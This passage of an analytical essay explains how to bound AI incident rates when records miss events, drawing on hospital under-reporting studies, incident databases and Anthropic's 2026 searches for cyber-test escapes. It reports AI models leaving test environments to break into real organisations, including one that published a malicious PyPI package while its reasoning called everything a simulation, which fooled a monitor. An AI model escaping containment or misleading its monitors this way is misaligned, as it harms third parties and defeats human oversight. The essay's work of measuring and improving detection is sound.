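|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 403 | 163,000 | none |
| 1% | 17 | 80 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a 10% chance of blindness, a continued absence of reports adds almost no evidence of safety once an unsafe system would have caused six incidents. An assessor who started from even odds can never get the chance that the system is unsafe below 1 in 11, or about 9%. One who started 90% sure that it was unsafe can't get below 47%.

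In this formula, m is the chance that the record would miss the system's incidents if the system were unsafe, which may be higher than the chance for AI systems in general. For example, a model with harmful aims of its own might also hide the evidence. The assessor has to estimate how likely the record is to miss that model's incidents, and how well the record captures ordinary software faults may be a poor guide.

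Waiting longer doesn't reduce m. The assessor needs evidence about the record itself, which a record with no incidents can't provide. A single genuine report of the same kind of incident would prove that such incidents can reach the record.

### Reporting rates measured in medicine

To measure q, researchers need a second source that shows the incidents the record missed. Hospitals have one, because staff document each patient's treatment whether or not they think anything went wrong.

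*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater…* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined the records of 795 adults treated at three large US hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers searched each chart for triggers, such as an abnormal test result or the use of an antidote, and then investigated whether medical care had harmed the patient. A physician had to approve their findings. The researchers compared the results with an automated screen of the hospitals' diagnostic codes and with incidents that staff had reported voluntarily.

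The three methods found 393 harmful events. Chart review found 354 of them, the automated screen 35 and voluntary reporting 4, so q was 1%. Classen and colleagues had picked these hospitals because they had well-established safety programmes. At one of them, staff had reported none of the 174 events, so its reporting system would have shown no harmful events for those patients.

The institute that developed the chart-review method paid for part of the study and had ties to its authors, but other evidence supports the finding. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 systematic review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many events as trigger-based chart review. Both figures may overstate the share of harm that gets reported, since chart review misses any harm that nobody wrote down.

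HHS OIG's 2012 study used a national sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Physicians reviewed the records and found 302 harmful events, and the hospitals answered questions about 293 of them. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured 40 of those 293, or 14%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because hospitals had to look for reports that were two years old and some may have withheld documents because they worried about liability.

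Every hospital in the study had a reporting system, and the administrators interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm. But administrators believed that staff hadn't thought there was anything to report for 62% of all the events. Often there had been no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% of the events were of a type that staff usually reported.

The inspector general later repeated the exercise with patients from October 2018. This time hospitals had captured 94 of 266 events, or 35%, although Advisory Board (2025) notes that the status of another 16% was unclear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) then examined whether hospitals had reported the 94 events to outside bodies. Medicare or state rules required them to report 15, of which they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other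 79. So 12 of the 94 captured events, or under 5% of all 266, are known to have been reported outside the hospital, not counting reports to confidential patient safety organisations.

Drug regulators also depend on voluntary reports. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 systematic review compared the number of side effects that doctors and others reported with the number found when hospitals or general practices monitored patients. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, they estimated that 94% of side effects went unreported, so q was 6%.

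### What carries over to AI

The hospital figures don't carry over to AI. The hospital studies counted all harm that needed treatment, including side effects that nobody could have prevented, and q might be higher for plain errors. AI developers who keep logs of every session also have an advantage, because software can search logs much faster than a nurse can read charts. Journalists are also more interested in chatbot mistakes than in hospital injuries such as bedsores.

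The ways in which hospital reports get lost also apply to AI. Most harm in hospitals went unreported, even though hospitals employ trained observers, give them a reporting system and sometimes have a legal duty to pass reports on. Ordinary users of AI have no such training and may not know where to send a report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 laws specifically requiring AI incident reports existed only in the EU and for a handful of frontier developers in California, with a similar New York law due in 2027. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that health care's reliance on voluntary reports had caused incidents to be missed. It recommended that AI regulators combine mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public.

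People also have to recognise an incident before they can report it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health professionals, and 43 of the 55 who had never reported a side effect said they would have done so if they had recognised one. People can easily mistake a side effect for a symptom of the illness, or an AI system's spreadsheet error for a colleague's.

For at least one kind of AI incident, q appears to be far lower than in any of the hospital studies. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news articles, had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, although two of the twelve were summary reports that together covered thousands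 of cases.

These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot and take the failure rate from tests on especially difficult conversations. The real totals may be much lower. But even if the 2024 estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still have held fewer than one in 10,000 of the conversations. This is partly because the news covers deaths and injuries, and most of these conversations presumably led to neither. The database may have a much higher q for suicides linked to chatbots than for harmful replies, so an assessor would have to decide whether a safety claim is about the suicides or the replies.

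### Are severe harms hard to hide?

A developer might reply that low reporting rates don't matter much for the incidents people fear most. Nurses may not report a rash, but a death draws the attention of relatives, lawyers and journalists. If q is close to 1 for the worst harms, an assessor who finds none in the record can accept that none occurred.

Medicine provides a test of this argument because researchers have measured how often several severe harms are reported. The nursing home figure is from a 2025 report listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

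| Severe harm | Share reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with injury in hospital | 5 of 5 | HHS OIG |
| Permanent disability or death in hospital | 2 of 18 | HHS OIG |
| Harmful events that led to death in three hospitals | 0 of 8 | Classen and colleagues |
| Nursing-home falls with major injury and hospitalisation | 57% | HHS OIG |
| Severe skin reactions to drugs at one Australian centre | 72% of 81 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |
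| Life-threatening allergic reactions to drugs | 48% of 80 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches, across Canada | 4% of 674 | *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* |

The rates range from 0 to 100%, so severity alone doesn't ensure that an incident is recorded. In the 2012 hospital study, severity made no measurable difference, with staff reporting 13% of the serious events and 14% of the temporary ones. The 2025 follow-up also found that hospitals were as likely to miss severe events as milder ones, according to Advisory Board.

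The type of harm mattered much more. A fall is sudden and easy to recognize, and hospitals train staff to report it. In the same study, staff reported none of the five blood clots related to patient care and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Both problems develop gradually. The severe-harm argument is therefore strongest for events like a driverless taxi hitting a pedestrian, which is sudden, public and obviously connected to the machine.

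People can notice a death without recognizing its cause. The 2012 study found four patients who had bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and the hospitals' reporting systems had captured none of these cases. The patients were already ill, and a death in hospital doesn't by itself suggest that the treatment was responsible. Similarly, a family may not learn that a relative had been discussing suicide with a chatbot unless they open the app. Someone whose loan application is refused may never find out that software made the decision.

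The people who do recognise the cause may have the most to lose from reporting it. In the 2025 study, hospitals had captured eight events that the law required them to report to their state, and they reported one. Of the other seven, two had contributed to a patient's death and two had caused permanent harm. Regulators can therefore miss serious events even when an institution knows about them and the law requires it to report them. This doesn't prove that the hospitals were hiding anything, and the inspector general thought that confusion about the rules was a likely reason.

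Legal exposure can also increase reporting. Mengesha and colleagues point out that large financial firms have to disclose data breaches, which gives them a strong reason to investigate whether an attacker took any data. Firms probably deal privately with attacks that don't lead to a breach, and some never notice a breach. A reporting law therefore raises q mainly for the events it names. The California and New York laws name catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, but they don't require anyone to publish the reports, so a regulator could know of several such incidents when the public record contains none.

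An assessor therefore needs a separate q for each kind of severe harm. Suppose an AI system completes a million sessions with no known serious incident. If q is 90% for sudden, public harms, the upper bound on their rate is 3.3 per million sessions. If q is 2% for harms that are hard to trace to AI, the upper bound on their rate is 150 per million. A developer who assumed the two kinds were equally common would use the average q of 46% and report a bound of 6.5 per million for all serious incidents, even though the record is compatible with 150 hidden incidents.

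## Testing how much a record misses by searching again

The hospital researchers measured q by finding injuries in patients' charts and checking which ones staff had reported. An AI developer can do much the same by searching its logs for the same period more than once and comparing the results. Anthropic did this in 2026, largely without planning to.

### Anthropic's searches

To test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, AI companies give it a mock computer system to break into. Anthropic runs many of these tests, some in environments from an outside firm, Irregular. In most of the tests, the model is supposed to have no internet access. Before 23 July 2026, Anthropic knew of no test in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

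According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A transcript is the full log of a run, including the model's written reasoning and its actions. For most tests, therefore, Anthropic could detect an incident only if the transcript was in the sample and the review identified it.

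On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company went through 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. The incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one exercise had attacked the same company.

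By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A developer that waited for victims to complain would not have heard about either case.

In August, while assembling transcripts for a planned METR investigation, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July review had missed. One contained the fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

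| When (2026) | What Anthropic searched | Incidents known |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | A sample of transcripts, for most tests | 0 |
| 23–24 July | 141,006 runs | 3 |
| August | Runs that the July review had missed | 4 |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | 4 |

On 22 July, Anthropic had no recorded incidents of this kind, although all four incidents had already happened. An assessor applying the rule of three that day to the 141,006 runs would have calculated an upper bound of 2.1 per 100,000. The six runs that Anthropic found two days later come to 4.3 per 100,000, twice that bound.

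The January incident also predates METR's March review, in which METR gave some weight to the weeks Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without major incidents. The incident doesn't contradict METR, because it happened in a test, with an early version of the model and without the usual cyber safeguards. But by the time of the review, the transcript had been in Anthropic's logs for about two months, and Anthropic didn't know what was in it.

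### Coverage and recognition

A search can miss an incident because it never examines the run, or because it examines the run and doesn't recognise the incident. The chance that a search finds an incident is therefore

q = coverage × recognition

where coverage is the share of incidents whose runs the search examines, and recognition is the share of those that it correctly identifies. If a search examines the runs behind 80% of incidents and recognises 90% of what it examines, q is 72%.

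Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had a great many transcripts, so it used AI agents to search them in its July review. This search left out a set of runs, and staff found the January incident when they later scanned that set. A better detector would not have helped in July because it would not have been run on those transcripts. A complete list of the test environments, with a check of which ones could actually reach the internet, might have helped.

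A search that leaves out a set of runs misses every incident in them. The July record did not cover those runs, so it would have shown no incidents from them whether they contained one break-in or fifty.

The September scan had much wider coverage, but it also relied on a filter. Claude read only the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass had picked out, about 2% of the total. This filter is sensible for attacks over the internet, which nearly always leave an address in the log. It would work poorly for harm that a model did inside Anthropic's own systems, so "no others of similar or worse severity" shouldn't be read as covering such harm.

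### Which runs belong in the count

Dividing the seven runs in the four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 69 million. The July figures, six runs in 141,006, give one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 3,000 times lower, although the models behaved no better, because the larger search added hundreds of millions of transcripts, and this kind of incident could not have happened in most of them.

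Runs without internet access aren't exposures, so they don't belong in n. Even 141,006 is probably too high, because it counts the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have got online. The number in which a misconfigured environment really was open may be far smaller. If that number were, say, 5,000, the rate would be more than one in a thousand.

The difficulty of the exercise matters as well. In three of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into the target it had been given. An open connection may therefore carry little risk in an exercise the model can solve, but much more in an impossible one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes separate tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Internet access was deliberately on, and the model took unsanctioned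 actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. This is a different kind of count from the four incidents, but it suggests how much a rate can depend on the conditions of the runs in the denominator.

### A monitor that missed the most worrying case

After the incidents, Anthropic replayed the transcripts of the first three to see whether its monitors would have caught them. One monitor works offline, with Claude Opus 4.8 reading transcripts after the fact and a second filter checking what it flags. Another is the classifier behind "auto mode" in the company's coding product, which blocks dangerous actions before they happen.

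| Model in the incident | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught it, but only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it | Would have blocked 7% |

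The Mythos 5 incident concerned Anthropic most. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation throughout, and the offline monitor treated it as one. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

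So the monitor would have caught two incidents out of three, but an assessor would be wrong to take its q to be 67%, because whether it recognized an incident depended on the model's own account of what it was doing. A model that gives a convincing false account is both more dangerous and harder to catch, and for incidents of that kind q could be close to zero even if the average is fairly high.

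The two monitors failed on different incidents, and together they would have responded to all three. Anthropic also found that its newer monitors, which stop a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, reliably catch these behaviours. But the company built them in response to these incidents, so the result doesn't show how well they would do on an incident nobody has thought of yet.

### Planted test events

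The most direct way to measure q is to plant events and count how many the normal process catches, and replaying old incidents comes close to this. For the email assistant, staff could set up dummy customer accounts and have the assistant send them unapproved offers, without telling the people who review the logs. If they plant 50 such offers and the reviewers report 40, the estimate of q is 80%.

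A 95% interval shows the uncertainty in q. It excludes any value at which a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 66% to 90%. A cautious assessor would use the bottom of that range in the formula from the last section, so a million sessions with no reported incidents would give an upper bound of 3 ÷ (1,000,000 × 0.66), or about 4.5 per million.

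Planted events also help estimate m, the chance that the record is blind. If even one planted offer reaches the incident log, the log can record such offers. If ten are planted and none reaches the log, the assessor has evidence that the log is blind to them, which is much more useful than another month without reported incidents.

What a test with planted events measures depends on where they are planted. If Anthropic had added fake break-ins to the 141,006 transcripts it reviewed in July, it might have measured accurately how often its review recognized a break-in and still learned nothing about the runs it had left out. To test coverage too, staff have to plant events where real ones would start, in this case inside the test environments, including those of outside partners. For a consumer product, that may mean having people pose as customers and complain.

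Someone has to invent planted events, so they tend to resemble the failures the company already worries about, and they are often more blatant than real ones. A team writing fake break-ins in June, for example, might not have thought to include hundreds of pages of reasoning about why the internet was fake. Transcripts of real incidents are therefore better test material, when a developer has them.

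### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers closely examine a random sample of runs, whether or not anything has flagged them. This gives an estimate of the incident rate that doesn't depend on the reporting process. The developer can also estimate q by checking how many of the incidents in the sample its usual monitors had already caught.

Audits work well for common problems. The case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 transcripts of the institute's own tests and revealed problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include examples of any problem that occurs in one run in a hundred, but it would have only about a one in four chance of including a problem that occurs in one run in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's July review.

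The July figures show how much reading it takes to find rare incidents in this way. A random sample of 1,000 from the 141,006 runs would have had a 4% chance of containing any of the six bad ones. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to draw about 55,000. The logs can also be enormous. In *Edition 14*, the journalist Hakan (2026) counts 1,022 pages in the published transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. It is therefore unsurprising that reviewing samples had turned up nothing before July. Anthropic hasn't said how large its samples were, but if they had covered 10% of all runs, they would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs in the four incidents, even if Anthropic had recognized every such run it sampled.

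The practical approach is automated screening followed by careful reading, as in September. An audit can then check the transcripts that the screen discarded, of which there were about 472 million that month. If reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the incident rate at one in a thousand, or 472,000 incidents among all the discarded transcripts. Nobody has any reason to think there are that many, but the audit couldn't rule it out. For very rare events, an assessor has to rely on knowing why the screen should work.

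### Comparison with an independent source

A developer can compare its record with one that somebody else keeps for a different purpose, instead of searching its own logs again. The share of incidents in the outside record that also appear in the developer's record is an estimate of q.

One of Anthropic's incidents appeared in an outside source before the company knew about it. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the malicious package on 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review. Hakan found in PyPI's public log that the repository had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication. Outsiders had therefore detected the event almost at once, but as ordinary malware, so it passed the detection filter and dropped out at the attribution filter.

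Anthropic's disclosure didn't name the package, and connecting the two records took a while. A member of an online group that hunts for traces of AI agents identified it, apparently in early August, and posted his account on 6 September. Hakan then checked the identification against public download figures, which showed 19 installations on the day in question, close to the 15 systems Anthropic had mentioned. The database entry, last changed on 9 September, now attributes the package to Anthropic's AI agent.

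Matching records is often the hardest part of a comparison like this. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page dates the package incident to 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it, and OSV dates it to 18 July. A program that matched records by date would count this as two incidents and wrongly list each database as missing one.

METR's investigation could become the best independent source on the four incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

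Two other reviews are easy to confuse with it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the OpenAI case. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's August risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For now, the count of four is based on Anthropic's own searches.

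At the end of August, METR (2026) stated that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's initial scan found only three of at least four incidents, so METR's may also have missed some.

### Capture-recapture

If two searches cover the same period, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

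In an invented example, two teams separately search a year of the email assistant's logs for unapproved messages. Team A finds 40, team B finds 30, and 24 messages are on both lists. Team A found 24 of team B's 30 messages, or 80%. If team A also found 80% of all the unapproved messages in the logs, its 40 messages are 80% of the total, and the total is 50.

In general, write N for the true number of incidents. The share of team B's incidents that team A also found should be about the same as the share of all incidents that team A found:

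overlap ÷ second count ≈ first count ÷ N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

N ≈ (first count × second count) ÷ overlap

With the numbers above, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. Together the teams found 46 different messages (40 + 30 − 24), so both teams missed about four. The method also gives q for each team, which is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%, for A and 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, for B.

This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. But some incidents are easier to find than others, and searchers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 100 unapproved messages. Fifty contain the word "discount", and each team independently finds 80% of those. The other fifty are worded differently, and neither team's software can detect them. Each team then finds 40 messages,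 with 32 on both lists, and the estimate is 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50. The two lists together contain 48 different messages, so the teams conclude that they have missed about 2 when they have missed 52.

The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap is too small. This happens if team B skips the logs that team A has already searched, or if two reports of the same incident aren't matched.

Anthropic's July review found three incidents, and its September scan found the same three and one more. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that none are missing. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, partly because of the arithmetic. Whenever a second search finds everything the first one found, the overlap equals the first count, so the two cancel and the estimate is just the second count. If there had been forty incidents and the September scan had found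 only these four, the estimate would still have been four.

The searches weren't independent either. Anthropic ran both on its own logs, and both relied on AI to look for signs of internet access. Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the September scan, so finding them again was partly a check that the scan worked. Both searches would have missed any run that Anthropic never logged, and might have missed a type of incident that Claude tends to excuse. Shared weaknesses like these make the estimate too low.

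Four known incidents are also too few to estimate the July review's detection rate precisely. If they are a fair sample of all incidents, the estimate is 3 in 4, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 99%. A search that finds three incidents has probably found them all if it catches 99% of incidents, but has probably missed about a dozen if it catches 19%.

I would be surprised if Anthropic's logs contained a dozen more break-ins as serious as these, given how much wider the September scan was.

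 The reason for doubting it is the scan's coverage, though, and the overlap between the two searches adds almost nothing.

A second search would be fairer if METR ran it with its own tools and without Anthropic's list. Even if METR found exactly the same four incidents, though, the 95% interval for the detection rate of Anthropic's scan would only narrow to 40–100%, because four incidents are too few to measure a rate precisely. Anthropic could get a larger sample by planting incidents. If it planted 50 realistic break-ins across its test environments and the scan caught all of them, the bottom of the interval would rise to 93%, at least for break-ins like the planted ones.

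## What public incident databases and official registers can show

Outsiders can't search an AI company's logs or plant test events in its systems, so they have to rely on public incident databases and on official registers, which hold the reports companies must make by law. Both can show that something has gone wrong, but how much an absence of entries means depends on what it takes for an event to be recorded.

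### How an event becomes an entry

Three public databases cover AI incidents in general. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a human editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. The usual test is whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. Editors attach later articles and lawsuits to the existing entry, so ten news stories about one crash count as one incident.

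These rules exclude many events that matter for safety. Errors that occur only in testing don't normally qualify, and neither do wrong answers that nobody acts on. If the email assistant's owner deletes an unapproved offer at the confirmation screen, that probably doesn't qualify either, because editors usually exclude events that a built-in safeguard stopped. This is sensible for an archive of harm, but it means the database doesn't show how many dangerous actions a system's safeguards have stopped.

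The second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and software does most of the work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI.
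2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label becomes the label of the event.
4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are likely to appear as a separate event, so a scandal that returns to the news after two weeks may count twice.

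The third, AIAAIC, stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit an entry, and entries are reviewed before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that AIAAIC's scope is broader than AIID's. One entry, for example, concerns scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, which would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. AIAAIC is narrower in another way, because it defines an incident as an event "that becomes public" and so excludes failures that nobody hears about.

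*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) counted 1,597 incidents in AIID on 27 July 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in September, removed duplicates and screened out OECD entries without actual harm, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIID and AIAAIC, which people edit by hand, together accounted for 2,872 of these. The other 6,129, about two thirds, appeared only in the OECD's monitor. Differences in scope explain some of this gap, but an assessor who searched only AIID would still have missed most of what was publicly known.

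### What a count measures

The number of entries to expect is roughly the number of exposures, times the incident rate, times the reporting probability:

entries ≈ n × r × q

Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix these three factors. If people use a system four times as much while its incident rate per use halves, the number of entries doubles even though each use is safer.

In a hand-edited database, q also depends on how much time a few people have. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in May 2024. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that 109 entries were added from February to April 2026, ending with number 1470, or about 36 a month. By late September, the newest entry on AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, or nearly 50 a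 month since April. The increase may reflect more harm caused by AI that summer or more work by the editors.

Some of those entries were for old events. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested for using a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. A local broadcaster had covered the arrest almost four years earlier, in October 2022.

Dividing the number of incidents by a measure of exposure would help if the measure is appropriate. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) found that the number of reported incidents was increasing while their share of all AI news events stayed stable. That share accounts for growth in news about AI but not for growth in use, so it can't show whether incidents per use went up or down.

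A country can have few entries in an incident database even if its AI is no safer than elsewhere. Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024 were in the United States and only 21 were in India, which has about four times as many people. Atherton and McGregor state that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents, and they expect English-language news, rich countries and prominent companies to be overrepresented.

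A system's absence from a database is stronger evidence of safety when the database has recorded the same kind of incident for comparable systems. Suppose AIID lists a dozen cases in which chatbots with tens of millions of users gave dangerous medical advice, and none for a rival that is equally popular in the same countries. That is some evidence that the rival is safer in this respect. The absence would provide hardly any evidence if the rival were a specialist tool that a few hospitals use under confidentiality agreements.

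### A test against California's crash reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads in California must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to find out how much one can learn from the AI Incident Database (AIID) without them.

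They borrowed the idea of phases from epidemiology, where officials may have to decide whether an outbreak is growing or fading before they have reliable case numbers. There were six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The researchers applied the same rules separately to AIID's entries on self-driving cars and to the DMV's collisions, and compared the results over 85 months. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 of the 85. By chance alone they would have agreed in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

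(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance, so AIID's phases were almost useless for inferring the DMV's. Slow reporting wasn't the main reason, because shifting one series by two months to allow for delays raised the correlation between the monthly counts only from 0.12 to 0.20.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable because AIID had no entries in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase, while companies reported at least one collision to the DMV in every month. The study's most useful result for judging a clean record is that AIID was empty in 54% of the months in which collisions are known to have happened. Even if AIID were always empty in months without collisions, an empty month would be only 1.85 times as likely when no collision happened as when at least one did (1 ÷ 0.54).

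This is a hard test for AIID, since many of the DMV's collisions were presumably minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. AIID probably covers deaths much better. But a developer who cites it as proof that "nothing happened" is making a claim about minor incidents too, and AIID misses too many of those to support it.

Abraham and colleagues also argued that experts can learn more from AIID than their statistical methods revealed. Using their knowledge of the industry to read the entries, they picked out June 2022, when the company Cruise appeared in California's record, and October 2023, when the incident that ended its operations there happened. This demonstration is less convincing than the comparison, because the researchers already knew what had happened to Cruise. One of them, Sean McGregor, is a co-author of AIID's editorial guide. They also identified only changes in how much the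 cars drove, which are useful for estimating n but don't show whether the driving became safer.

### Harm to workers

An incident can be in a database and still be hard to find. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) looked for harm to workers in the OECD's monitor and AIID. The monitor had a label for affected workers, and a search for the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 returned 600 incidents. AIID had no such label, so Ledford downloaded all 721 of its incidents, searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", and read the matches, which left 57 incidents.

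The two searches used different definitions and covered different countries and years, so these figures don't show that the monitor is ten times as complete as AIID. About 35% of the monitor's 600 incidents were future threats, and its label also covered people who build AI systems. Ledford's stricter definition for AIID included only harm or risk that AI had already brought to the workplace.

The search terms missed relevant incidents and returned irrelevant ones. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but six are too few to cover the subject. "Compensation" matched 33, of which only 11 were relevant, partly because the word also appears in reports of consumer settlements. An assessor who searched AIID for one plausible word and found nothing relevant might therefore have missed dozens of cases. Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage, and Ledford warned that relying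 on news may overrepresent industries such as entertainment.

### Company filings

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose important risks and events to investors in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Someone judging an AI company's safety might expect serious incidents to appear in those filings.

Listed companies seldom disclose specific AI incidents in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) to 21 listed companies and searched what each company filed in the following 12 months. A filing identified the incident in four cases and mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence in three more. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about that kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related. The researchers then read all the relevant filings in full for 40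 incidents from the last two groups and found no missed disclosures. This implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 7.2% of the incidents in those groups had a missed disclosure, close to the 7.5% given by the rule of three.

As a record of AI incidents, the filings had a q of 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 3.3%. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and few incidents meet that standard for a company the size of Alphabet, so the low figure doesn't mean that companies broke the law. The incidents that appeared in filings tended to involve large sums or formal legal action. The property company Zillow, for example, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for Cruise.

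Allmendinger and colleagues asked an easier question, whether the company had warned of the same type of harm at all. They used language models to classify the incidents and filings, and checked samples by hand. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of harm before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

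Both studies began with incidents that were already public, so neither can show how often filings reveal something new. They also leave out most of the industry. Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined list, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company except Alphabet, wasn't registered.

### What the law requires companies to report

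A reporting law raises q mainly for the events it names, and the current AI laws set the threshold high.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
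| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and infrastructure |
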